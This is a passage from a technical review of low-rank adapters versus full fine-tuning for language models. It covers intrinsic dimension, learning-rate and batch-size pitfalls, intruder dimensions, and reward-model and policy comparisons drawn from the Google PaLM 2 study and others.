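| 100,352 | 54.6 | 78.0 | 37.1 | 16.7 |
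| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 78.2 | 38.6 | 20.0 |

On average, training 13 parameters recovers 66% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 recovers 87%. The share varies widely between benchmarks. With 13 parameters, it is 74% on MATH500 but only 11% on Minerva Math. The full fine-tuning scores come from another team's runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

Other models needed more parameters. On the same benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B recovered 29% of the improvement with 196 parameters and about 80% with 100,352. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have been trained on similar problems during pretraining, which would make the task unusually easy for it to learn.

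They caution that their results cover only maths. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, have since extended the method to programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a rank-64 adapter by reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate it, with feedback on every token. The small adapter kept 84% to 97% of the larger one's accuracy. On maths problems, its reward was about 10% higher than that of a TinyLoRA adapter trained directly by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. The small adapter could therefore represent a better solution than direct training reached in the same number of steps.

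Zhu and colleagues also used the update's small size to bound the generalisation gap. The bound grows with √(C/m), where C is the number of bits needed to store the compressed update and m is the number of training prompts. It guaranteed accuracy within 6% to 11% of the measured accuracy, which makes it much more informative than a bound with an unknown constant. The guarantee no longer holds if the inputs change, unless labelled examples of the new kind are available.

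### Searching without gradients

If an adapter has only a few trainable parameters, a developer can search over their values directly. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues did this with Bayesian optimisation, which needs no gradients, in *How Low Can You Go* (October 2026), a follow-up to TinyLoRA. Their program picks parameter values and has the adapted model attempt 256 training problems. It then fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the values and uses it to pick the next ones. They compared this method with reinforcement learning on the same rank-2 TinyLoRA adapters, using ten models from four families.

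With two trainable parameters on Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.2 points and the search raised it by 7.1. The adapter could therefore represent a better solution than gradient training found. With four parameters, the gains were 6.9 and 10.3 points, respectively. The search's advantage faded at eight parameters, and with 64 or 256 the search tended to do worse than reinforcement learning.

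Three other base models, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, barely improved under either method with four or fewer parameters. A search over so few parameters can cover the space fairly well, so these adapters probably contained no good solution. But the search stayed within the range of values that reinforcement learning could have reached, so a good solution could still exist outside that range.

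Kulkarni and colleagues also measured accuracy with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely word. The figures above are for sampled answers, where the model picks each word at random according to its probabilities. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.9% on GSM8K with sampling and 88.0% with greedy decoding. Reinforcement learning with four parameters raised the sampled score by 6.9 points and lowered the greedy score by 1.3. Most of the improvement on GSM8K therefore seems to come from the model giving its best answer more consistently, rather than solving problems it couldn't solve before. A reward model outputs a score without sampling, so it can't improve in this way.

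### From parameter counts to rank

The small parameter counts in the random-subspace experiments are weaker evidence about rank than they appear. Even one random direction in weight space changes every entry of every matrix. A random 4096 by 4096 matrix has rank 4096 and a stable rank of about 1,000, so training a single number in a random subspace would produce a high-rank update. A rank-1 adapter has millions of parameters, but its update to each matrix has a rank of at most 1. The 207-parameter result for RoBERTa-Large therefore does not prove that a low-rank adapter would have worked.

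The two are connected in the near-linear regime. Suppose that, as in the toy problem, an update is good if it satisfies d linear conditions. Jang and colleagues' argument for the rank of an optimal solution then applies with d in place of KN, so there is a good update whose rank r in every matrix satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ d. This gives a rank of at most 19 for d = 207 and at most 127 for d = 8,192. These are rough guides, because the updates that reach 90% of full performance may form a more complicated set. For the summarisation task, the formula sets no useful limit, because it gives a rank in the thousands, higher than any matrix in that model can have.

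TinyLoRA's main experiments used r = 2, so an ordinary rank-2 adapter on the same matrices could represent every update they produced. The result with 13 parameters therefore shows that rank 2 is enough for most of the maths improvement in that Qwen model. An ordinary rank-2 adapter would also have far more freedom, because its directions are learned.

That freedom matters because subspaces chosen with information from training typically needed significantly fewer dimensions than random ones in a comparison cited by *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024). *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) applies the same idea to language models by looking for subspaces that suit a particular task. Schioppa's very high figures for summarisation therefore don't show that a much smaller adapter would fail at it.

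### The last tenth of performance

Li and colleagues chose the 90% threshold because the dimension needed to match the normal model completely was unstable. It could be nearly as high as D when the normal model was very well tuned, and it dropped sharply when the restriction slightly improved generalisation. This threshold is reasonable for comparing the difficulty of tasks, but too lenient for judging whether a reward model or a safety fine-tune is good enough.

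If a reward model reaches 70% pairwise accuracy with full fine-tuning, a restricted version passes the threshold at 63%. Guessing gets 50%, so the restricted version needs only 13 of the 20 points that full fine-tuning adds. If the better response in the data is usually the longer one, a model that only compares lengths might pass.

The problem is worse for refusals. If full fine-tuning produces a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests, a restricted model can pass by refusing only 89.1%, which raises the attack success rate from 1% to 10.9%. The failures could also all be of one kind. If 5% of the test requests were in a rare language, a model that answered all of those and refused everything else would pass easily. The Minerva Math scores show that such uneven losses happen with very small adapters.

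### Preference and refusal data

No published study appears to have measured the intrinsic dimension of a language-model reward model or a refusal fine-tune. For preferences, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) comes closest. The researchers learn a reward model from 60 comparisons inside a 200-dimensional subspace. Their reward models are small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and they score sequences of actions instead of text. The researchers fixed the 200 dimensions in advance for most experiments and derived the subspace from an initial training run, so 200 is not a measured minimum. For refusals, *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) investigates which weights carry the behaviour, but it does not measure how few parameters training would need to produce it.

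The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A team could train reward models on the same comparisons with TinyLoRA adapters of increasing size, and measure how much of the improvement over guessing each one recovers for each kind of prompt. For refusals, it could vary adapter size in the same way and measure the attack success rate for each kind of harmful request.

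## General comparisons of adapters with full fine-tuning

The most direct way to test an adapter is to train the same model on the same data with the adapter and with full fine-tuning, then compare the results. "LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" (2021) reported that LoRA matched full fine-tuning, mostly on fairly easy tasks such as classifying sentences, while some later work on code found that adapters performed worse. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much the adapters had to learn and how carefully the researchers tuned the training.

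### Code and maths on Llama-2-7B

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, an open model, to write code and solve maths problems. For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or web pages about maths. For instruction tuning, they used questions with worked answers, totalling 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for maths. They put adapters of rank 16, 64 or 256 on every large matrix in each transformer block. They tested code on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and maths on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

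| Training | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 20 billion tokens of raw text | 16.2 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Maths, 20 billion tokens of raw text | 15.8 | 16.3 | 20.2 | 29.3 |
| Code, 4 passes over the instruction data | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 47.0 |
| Maths, 4 passes over the instruction data | 58.0 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 64.2 |

Adapters fell well behind full fine-tuning in continued pretraining, and the gap grew with the amount of data. After 20 billion tokens of maths, the rank-16 adapter had barely improved on the 14.5% that Llama-2-7B scores on GSM8K without the extra training. With instruction data, rank 256 was enough to match full fine-tuning on code, which reached 49.7% after eight passes, and rank 64 came close on maths. Biderman and colleagues suggest that a lower rank is enough for maths because maths problems in English are closer than code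 to the model's original training text. Reward models and safety fine-tunes use amounts of data much closer to those of instruction tuning than to those of continued pretraining.

The gap for raw code is less certain than the gap for raw maths. The code test has only 164 problems, so a score near 25% has a sampling error of about 3 points, almost as large as the 3.9-point gap between rank 256 and full fine-tuning. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so its 9-point gap is very unlikely to come from the choice of problems. Biderman and colleagues report a thorough learning-rate search for each method, but the settings they list for raw code use the same learning rate for both. In their sweeps on instruction data, the best rate for adapters was about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning, so the adapters may have trained too slowly on raw code.

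They also measured forgetting, the loss of abilities unrelated to the new task, using three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. After four passes over the code instructions, the rank-256 model averaged 63.1% on these tests and the fully fine-tuned model averaged 51.2%. The rank-256 model was also slightly better at code, so learning less is not the only reason adapters forget less. On maths, however, full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. A reward model judges responses on many topics that its preference data barely cover, so it could benefit from an adapter that preserves general abilities.

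Biderman and colleagues examined the weight updates from full fine-tuning on raw code. The number of singular values needed to account for 90% of an update's squared size was 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. For one 4096 by 4096 attention matrix, it was more than 1,500. The number was already high at the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, and it rose with further training.

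This is weak evidence that the task needs a high rank. Biderman and colleagues show that adding a little random noise to a matrix produces a similar pattern of singular values, and note that their analysis doesn't rule out low-rank solutions that training did not find. The run also used almost no weight decay, and in experiments by Kim and colleagues, training without weight decay produced a high-rank update even on a task that had a low-rank solution.

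### When an adapter runs out of room

In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines varied the rank from 1 to 512 and swept the learning rate separately for each condition. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, and measured loss instead of benchmark scores. Loss is less noisy, so small differences between ranks are easier to see.

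High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning produced nearly the same learning curve. Lower-rank adapters followed that curve at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Their loss kept decreasing, but more slowly, so an adapter that is too small for its data can look as if it just needs more training.

This pattern fits the results on raw text, where 20 billion tokens carry, by the bit count, about 13 times as much information as a rank-256 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model can store. It fits the results on code instructions less well. By the same estimate, a rank-16 adapter can store the information in all 73 million tokens, yet it finished 11 points behind full fine-tuning. One reason may be that the estimate of 2 bits per parameter describes what a network can store after very long training. Thinking Machines say they cannot yet predict accurately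 when an adapter will fall behind.

The largest recent comparison found a small but consistent advantage for full fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten. Each run made one pass over 5,000 examples, and the adapters had rank 64. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but the adapters typically achieved 98% of its improvement.

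At the recommended settings, the average gap in loss was 0.008 nats (natural-log units) per token for the smallest model and 0.003 for the largest. A gap of 0.008 nats means that the fully fine-tuned model gives each correct token about 0.8% more probability, on average. Most benchmarks could not detect a difference that small. The 72 comparisons share models and datasets, so they are not independent, but a result this one-sided is unlikely to be chance. The result is also compatible with the near-identical curves that Thinking Machines found.

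O'Neill and colleagues also tried other ranks on two of the models. Rank 8 was 0.006 to 0.010 nats worse than rank 64, and going from 64 to 128 made almost no difference. They used one learning rate for all ranks, and that choice could explain part of this pattern. In an earlier experiment on writing clinical notes, Baseten (2025) found that ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning once the dataset reached 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up.

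Reinforcement learning needed far less capacity, as expected from the bit count. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset, rewarding each correct answer. A rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. They avoided Qwen for this test because its pretraining had included data that improves maths. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B gave nearly identical learning curves at every rank they tried, and similar results on held-out competition problems.

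In these runs a program compared each answer with the known solution, so there was no learned reward model whose mistakes the policy could exploit. The runs show that a rank-1 policy can learn to earn reward as well as an unrestricted one, but they do not test whether it is less prone to reward hacking.

### A checklist for later studies

Five questions help to judge whether a comparison between adapters and full fine-tuning is fair:

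- Did the researchers tune the learning rate separately for each method?
- Did they put adapters on all the large matrices, including the feed-forward ones?
- Were the dataset and the training run large enough to reveal a capacity limit?
- Did they check whether the result depends on the batch size?
- Did they repeat each run with several random seeds?

The learning rate is the easiest setting to get wrong because adapters and full fine-tuning need very different values. Thinking Machines fitted a formula to sweeps of 14 models and found that the best rate for adapters was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. They suggest about 15 times for very short runs. O'Neill and colleagues found a higher typical ratio of 33, perhaps partly because their matched runs lasted only about 80 to 310 steps. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) gives the usual range as 10 to 100. A study that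 uses the same rate for both methods will therefore usually put adapters at a disadvantage.

Adapters can also be more sensitive to the learning rate. In the sweeps by Biderman and colleagues, no adapter trained at another rate reached 90% of the best adapter's score, while full fine-tuning had two or three acceptable alternatives to its best rate. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect unsafe prompts, using the preset learning rate lowered accuracy by 3.4 points for the adapter and only 0.2 for full fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may be an exception, since adapters had a wider range of good rates than full fine-tuning in the maths runs by Thinking Machines.

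Poor tuning is common in research on LoRA. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. Only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. When they tuned ordinary LoRA and nine variants, the best scores of all ten methods were within 1–2% of each other, although some of the original papers had claimed improvements of 10% or more.

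The scaling constant α interacts with the learning rate. The standard formula multiplies the adapter's update by α/r, which shrinks as the rank r rises, so a study that keeps α fixed may underestimate how well high-rank adapters perform. Biderman and colleagues found that a rank-256 adapter did much better with α = 512 than with α = 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines kept α at 32 and still matched full fine-tuning at high ranks, so a fixed α does not always hurt performance if the learning rate is right.

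The choice of layers to adapt can matter more than the number of trainable parameters. The original LoRA adapted only the attention query and value matrices, as Li and colleagues note, and many later studies also adapted only attention matrices. Thinking Machines compared two adapters of almost the same size for Llama-3.1-8B. One had rank 256 on the attention matrices (250 million parameters) and the other had rank 128 on the feed-forward matrices (240 million). The attention-only adapter did clearly worse, and adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones did not improve performance.

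They suggest this is because the layers with the most parameters usually contribute most to the kernel that Malladi and colleagues studied, which governs early training. In these models, the feed-forward layers have the most parameters, and an attention-only adapter doesn't train them, whatever its rank.

A short training run can hide the limits of a low-rank adapter. Thinking Machines found that, with the usual α/r scaling, adapters of different ranks had almost identical learning curves early in training. If a team trains a rank-8 and a rank-128 reward model for a few hundred steps and sees no difference, the runs may have been too short. Training length can also change whether full fine-tuning or an adapter scores higher. When Biderman and colleagues trained on maths instruction data, full fine-tuning scored 4.7 points higher than a rank-256 adapter after one pass through the data, but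 1.5 points lower after eight.

Large batches can create a gap between adapters and full fine-tuning that doesn't depend on rank. A batch is the group of examples the optimiser processes before each update. On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found only a small gap at a batch size of 32. The gap widened as the batch grew and was about the same at every rank. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so a well-tuned comparison may avoid the problem.

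*Beware of the Batch Size* (Lee and Lee, 2026) shows that an arbitrary choice of batch size can make comparisons between LoRA variants misleading. Two variants, PiSSA and MiLoRA, start their adapters from opposite ends of the pretrained matrix's singular values, and the inventors of each had reported that theirs was better. Lee and Lee tested both across a range of batch sizes and found that PiSSA won with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones, which matched the settings in the original papers. Batch size alone changed accuracy by more than 10%, even with a new learning-rate sweep at each size. They also found that the smallest batch was not always the best, and that accuracy held up at larger batch sizes when the dataset was larger.

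Repeating runs with different seeds shows how much of a difference between methods is due to chance. Biderman and colleagues trained one model per condition, so their small gaps could change with another seed. When Thinking Machines trained a model with 1 billion parameters, high-rank adapters beat full fine-tuning on one dataset and lost on the other, and they suggest that random variation may explain this. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* has a much better design in this respect, with 15 seeds per method. Ten of the 15 adapter runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. But all of these runs used the preset learning rate that lowered the adapters' score by 3.4 points, and adding more seeds would not correct for that.

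### Intruder dimensions

Even when both methods reach the same score, they can change the weights in different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found a pattern in adapter-trained models that was almost absent from fully fine-tuned ones. They call it an intruder dimension, and they detect it in each weight matrix as follows:

1. Split the matrix before and after fine-tuning into its singular values and directions.
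2. Take the strongest directions of the fine-tuned matrix, usually the top ten.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each of these and every direction of the original matrix. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.
4. Count a direction as an intruder if even its closest match falls below a threshold ε, such as 0.5.

Written as a formula, the fine-tuned direction y is an intruder if

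max over i of cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the original directions. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the original directions span the whole space, so y cannot be at right angles to all of them. But it can be an even mixture of all 4096, with a cosine of only 1/64 to each. An intruder is therefore a strong new combination of old directions and does not lie outside the space that the original matrix used.

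Low-rank adapters encourage intruders because they have to concentrate the update in a few directions, while full fine-tuning tends to spread it out. Suppose the largest singular value of a pretrained matrix is 10, and fine-tuning adds a random direction with strength 12. The new direction becomes the strongest in the resulting matrix. If an update of the same total size were spread evenly over 1,000 directions, each would have a strength of only 12/√1000 ≈ 0.38, which would slightly shift the existing strong directions without displacing them.

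Shuttleworth and colleagues examined their own RoBERTa-base models and the larger Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained. In Llama-2-7B, adapters up to rank 256 had intruders among the top ten directions, but a rank-2048 adapter did not. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none in the top ten. The contrast was weaker for code, where the fully fine-tuned model had about as many intruders as the adapter models when directions beyond the top ones were included.

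The number of intruders depended on the training settings as well as the rank. In a learning-rate sweep with rank-8 adapters on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, higher rates produced more intruders and more forgetting, measured as loss on text like that used in pretraining. The rank correlation between intruders and forgetting was 0.97, while test accuracy had no significant relation to the number of intruders. Keeping α at 8 instead of raising it with the rank also produced more intruders and more forgetting, even at high ranks. Adapters usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but they caused more at the highest learning rates.

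To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training:

W_new = W_tuned + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here σ is the intruder's singular value, u and v are its output and input directions, and λ is the fraction of its strength that remains. For a rank-8 RoBERTa model trained on QQP, setting λ to 0.7 removed a third of the forgetting and left accuracy unchanged. Weakening a neighbouring direction from the original matrix made forgetting worse, so the benefit did not come from shrinking the weights in general. The method was less successful in some other models. For a rank-16 Llama-2-7B adapter trained on maths, setting λ to 0.3 removed 46.5% of the forgetting but reduced test accuracy by 15%, so the intruders in that model evidently encoded part of what it had learned.

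Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived how strong an adapter must be to create an intruder. They use the singular values of the original matrix to calculate a threshold θ, and predict an intruder when

(α/r) × σ₁(BA) > θ

where σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the product BA. They scaled 18 trained adapters up and down, and the predicted strength was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of the layers. That figure alone is not impressive, because assigning every layer its adapter's median measured threshold gives 83%. But the formula needs no such measurements, and it also predicts which layers will develop intruders first.

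How often intruders appeared depended heavily on the pretrained model. Xie and Alanwar trained rank-256 adapters on several models and found intruders in 91% of layers in Mistral-7B, 8–17% in Llama and Qwen, and none in OLMo-2. A finding about rank-256 adapters on one open model may therefore not hold for another. They also found that full fine-tuning spreads its update so widely that it stays far below the threshold in every layer.

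Intruders can accumulate when developers fine-tune a model several times. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. The adapter models lost performance on earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model, and the lowest-rank adapters did worst. Refusals might weaken in the same way if a team merges a chat adapter, then a refusal adapter, then an adapter for a new product. But all six tasks were classification tasks, and the experiment didn't measure refusals.

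### Equal scores and different solutions

Many different settings of the weights can produce the same test score, because the score depends only on the model's outputs for the test inputs. On MNLI, Shuttleworth and colleagues got 87.5% with full fine-tuning and 87.0% with a rank-8 adapter, yet the two models differed in how much they had forgotten from pretraining. Changing the adapter's learning rate affected its forgetting far more than its accuracy.

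An adapter can score about as well as full fine-tuning on one test and worse on another. Biderman and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on Tülu-v2-mix, a general mixture of about 326,000 instruction examples. On an 80-question chat test, the rank-16 model was within one standard error of full fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the same training runs reached 28.0% at best with rank 16 and 32.4% with full fine-tuning. The chat test may have been too small or noisy to detect the difference, or the adapter may have learned the conversational style but less maths.

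Even a lower loss does not guarantee better behaviour. O'Neill and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the datasets, but an AI judge scored the Llama models' responses lower. Within a single model, dataset and training method, a lower loss usually went with better responses, but a comparison between adapters and full fine-tuning changes the training method, so that pattern may not hold.

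Pairwise accuracy has the same weakness for reward models. Suppose an adapter-trained reward model and a fully fine-tuned one each pick the preferred response in 750 of 1,000 pairs. They might make the same 250 mistakes, or they might make entirely different ones and disagree on 500 pairs. A policy trained against one could then learn very different behavior from a policy trained against the other. Researchers can reveal such differences by reporting how often the two reward models agree and how accurate each is on different kinds of prompt.

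## Reward model accuracy on familiar data

Sidahmed and colleagues at Google made the most direct comparison for reward models. They trained them on the same preferences with adapters and with full fine-tuning, then did the same for policies. They tested each reward model on held-out examples from the same source as its training data and concluded that the two methods perform about equally well. Their results are consistent with that conclusion, but also with real gaps of a few points in either direction.

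### The Google comparison

The experiments used three sizes of PaLM 2, an older Google language model (XXS, XS and S, from smallest to largest), and Gemini Pro for questions about images. The adapters covered only the attention matrices, which general comparisons have found to be a weak choice, and had less than 0.1% as many parameters as the large model.

The harmlessness data consist of 42,000 comparisons. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and picked the less harmful of two. For helpfulness, Sidahmed and colleagues used about 349,000 training pairs of Reddit comments, with readers' votes as the preference. For summarisation, they used 92,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives pairwise accuracy for PaLM 2 S, in percent:

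| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 77.2 |
| Rank 4 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| Rank 8 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 77.3 |
| Rank 16 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 76.6 | 83.2 | 78.7 |

The headline results for these three tasks match the rank-4 row, where adapters win two tasks and lose one. Rank 4 is the best rank for helpfulness and summarisation. At rank 16, the adapter loses all three tasks by 1.6 to 1.9 points.

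Accuracy does not rise steadily with rank on any of the three tasks. On a fourth, in which the reward model judges whether an action on an Android phone is correct, accuracy rises steadily from 90.8% at rank 1 to 92.2% at rank 16, and full fine-tuning reaches 93.1%. This could reflect a rank limit, but it could also be chance, because four numbers fall in increasing order by luck one time in 24, and Sidahmed and colleagues tested several tasks.

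In the smallest model, adapters fell slightly short of full fine-tuning on the text tasks, by 0.9 points on harmlessness, 0.9 to 2.4 on helpfulness and 2.2 on summarisation. Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that adapters work better as the model grows. The summarisation results fit this conclusion, as the rank-4 adapter trailed by 2.2 points in the smallest model and 1.3 in the middle one, but led by 1.0 in the largest. On the phone task, however, the rank-4 adapter led by 1.4 and 1.1 points in the two smaller models and trailed by 1.9 in the largest.

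### How large a difference the study could detect

On harmlessness, accuracy rises from 76.0% at rank 1 to 79.1% at rank 8, then falls to 75.0% at rank 16. There is no obvious reason why doubling the rank would lower a reward model's accuracy by 4 points, so the drop is probably noise. Sidahmed and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs with different seeds, so the size of the noise has to be estimated from other data.

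Part of the uncertainty in measured accuracy comes from the choice of test pairs. The helpfulness data have about 18,400 held-out pairs in each split, so an accuracy near 82% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.4 points, or less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Sidahmed and colleagues do not give the size of the harmlessness test set. If it had 2,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 1.3 points.

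The rest comes from training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* offers a rough guide, although it covers small classifiers of unsafe prompts and not reward models. Across 15 seeds, the accuracy of its adapter-trained encoder had a standard deviation of 2.0 points at the preset learning rate and 0.65 at a tuned one. To detect a difference 80% of the time, a study needs it to be about 2.8 standard errors. With one run per method, the lower seed variation and the test sets above, that works out as follows:

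- On helpfulness, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 2.8 points.
- On harmlessness, it is about 4.5 points.

Every difference from full fine-tuning in the table is smaller than these limits, as is the 4.1-point drop between ranks 8 and 16. The table therefore cannot show which rank is best, or whether adapters match full fine-tuning to within a point or two. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* also cites simulations in which comparisons with one run per method produced a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones.

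The helpfulness results are the best evidence of a real gap. All four adapters scored 1.0 to 2.3 points below full fine-tuning on a large test set. But the four comparisons share a single full fine-tuning run, which may have scored high by chance. If the gap is real, rank is probably not the cause, because rank 16 did no better than rank 4. The lack of adapters on the feed-forward layers is a more likely explanation.

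The learning-rate sweeps may have favoured adapters on harmlessness and summarisation, the two tasks where the headline results have adapters ahead. Sidahmed and colleagues tried five rates from 0.00001 to 0.0005 on these tasks. Full fine-tuning did best at the lowest rate, so an even lower one might have been better, while the best rates for adapters were well inside the range. On helpfulness and the phone task, the best rate for full fine-tuning was inside the range, and full fine-tuning outperformed adapters.

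The gap between adapters and full fine-tuning can disappear with better tuning and more seeds. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, the fully fine-tuned encoder led by 2.1 points at the preset learning rates. The researchers then used the same search to choose the learning rate for each method and trained 15 new models per method. The adapters, which had rank 16 and covered all the large matrices, averaged 84.4%, and full fine-tuning averaged 84.1%. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from zero to 0.75 points in the adapters' favour. No one appears to have run an equally careful test on a reward model.

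### Policies trained with adapters

Sidahmed and colleagues then trained policies by reinforcement learning, with one fixed reward model for each dataset. This isolates the effect of an adapter in the policy, but doesn't test whether an adapter in the reward model changes the resulting policy.

A larger model, PaLM 2 L, judged the results. On harmlessness it gave a yes-or-no verdict on each response. On helpfulness and summarisation it compared the policy's response with one from a baseline model. These are the scores for PaLM 2 S, in percent:

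| Training | Harmless | Helpful | Reddit summaries | Chat summaries | Phone actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 77.7 |
| Rank 1 | 98.2 | 57.9 | 85.0 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| Rank 4 | 96.7 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 73.9 | 84.5 |
| Rank 8 | 97.7 | 58.3 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 85.4 |
| Rank 16 | 96.4 | 61.3 | 86.5 | 75.5 | 86.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.6 | 63.0 | 87.0 | 73.2 | 81.6 |

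For policies, the main results use the best adapter rank for each task: rank 1 for harmlessness, rank 16 for the other four, and rank 32 for questions about images. Full fine-tuning was tried only once. If four adapter runs differed only by chance, the best would score on average about one standard deviation above their mean.

The paper contradicts itself on whether rank matters here. According to the main text, policies improve as rank rises, but according to the caption of the detailed table, performance does not vary significantly with rank. The results fit the main text better. Rank 16 beat rank 1 on every task except harmlessness, and the rank-1 policy ended with the same score it started with on phone actions.

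This differs from the well-tuned maths runs by Thinking Machines, in which a rank-1 adapter on every large matrix performed as well as full fine-tuning. For the Reddit policies, Sidahmed and colleagues report a single learning rate of 0.00001, the same value that suited full fine-tuning in their reward models. Adapters usually need a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does, so these policies may have learned too slowly.

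The harmlessness scores are too close to 100% to separate the methods. The judge, PaLM 2 L, agreed with human raters on about 91% of harmlessness judgements in a small check, so differences of 1 or 2 points between policies mean little. A policy could also get a perfect score by refusing everything, since the judge decided only whether a response was harmful.

The gaps were much larger in the smaller models, and neither method was consistently better. On Reddit summaries, the smallest model scored 48.4% with full fine-tuning and 31.7% with a rank-16 adapter, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the shortfall as marginal. On phone actions, the middle model scored 52.4% with full fine-tuning and 69.4% with the adapter. Gaps of about 17 points in opposite directions suggest that these training runs were unstable.

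*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a newer comparison, with rank-32 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. The researchers trained policies on AI judges' scores, using three versions of the reward, and tested them on 1,000 prompts. With full fine-tuning, the average scores were 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330. With adapters, all three were 0.295 (confidence interval about ±0.02). The researchers suggest that the adapter's capacity, not the quality of the reward, limited these policies. Slow learning would give the same result, because policies that barely move from a common starting point will score alike whatever the reward. A learning-rate sweep would help distinguish these explanations.

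### Adapters and frozen features

Training only a small scoring layer, or head, on a language model's final internal vectors takes less compute than training an adapter. The language model itself stays unchanged, which is equivalent to a low-rank update with a rank of zero in every matrix below the head. Comparing this method with adapters therefore shows how much a reward model gains from changing the language model at all.

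*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, includes this comparison. The researchers wanted reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, so they trained several scorers and measured how much the scorers disagreed. One method used eight rank-16 adapters, each with its own head. Another used 20 small neural networks on frozen features. A third put a single linear head on frozen features and estimated uncertainty statistically. They trained on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of reward model accuracy. RewardBench's prompts come from different sources than the training data, so this test is slightly harder than the Google one.

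They ranked the methods by a score that combines accuracy with confidence. The reward model gives each response a range of plausible scores, and a prediction counts as confident if the two ranges don't overlap. Write w for pairwise accuracy, C for the share of all pairs that the model gets confidently right and F for the share it gets confidently wrong. Then

score = C / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − F / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

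A model with 80% accuracy that is confidently right on half of all pairs and confidently wrong on 5% scores 0.60 − 0.14 = 0.46. If it were confidently wrong on 10%, the score would drop to 0.32.

The ranking of methods depended on the starting model. From Qwen3, a general-purpose model, the adapter ensemble beat both methods that used frozen features. The researchers also started from Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen3 models that another team had already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The frozen-feature methods did much better from these models, and the single linear head scored best in most settings. A reward model apparently needs changes below the head mainly when the starting model has not yet learned to represent preferences. This fits the finding by Aghajanyan and colleagues that better pretrained models need fewer trainable parameters.

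The methods differed less in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated reward model gives many responses a 70% chance of winning, about 70% of them win. For the two Qwen3 models that the researchers examined closely, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the average gap between predicted and actual rates was below 10 percentage points for every method. This similarity is partly by design, because the researchers preferred settings with a gap below 5 points on validation data.

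*RewardUQ* has no matching ensemble of fully fine-tuned reward models, and it tests adapters only at rank 16. It tests frozen features on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but adapters only up to 4 billion because of the cost. Its results favour adapters over frozen features when the starting model is general-purpose, but they do not show whether adapters are less accurate than full fine-tuning.

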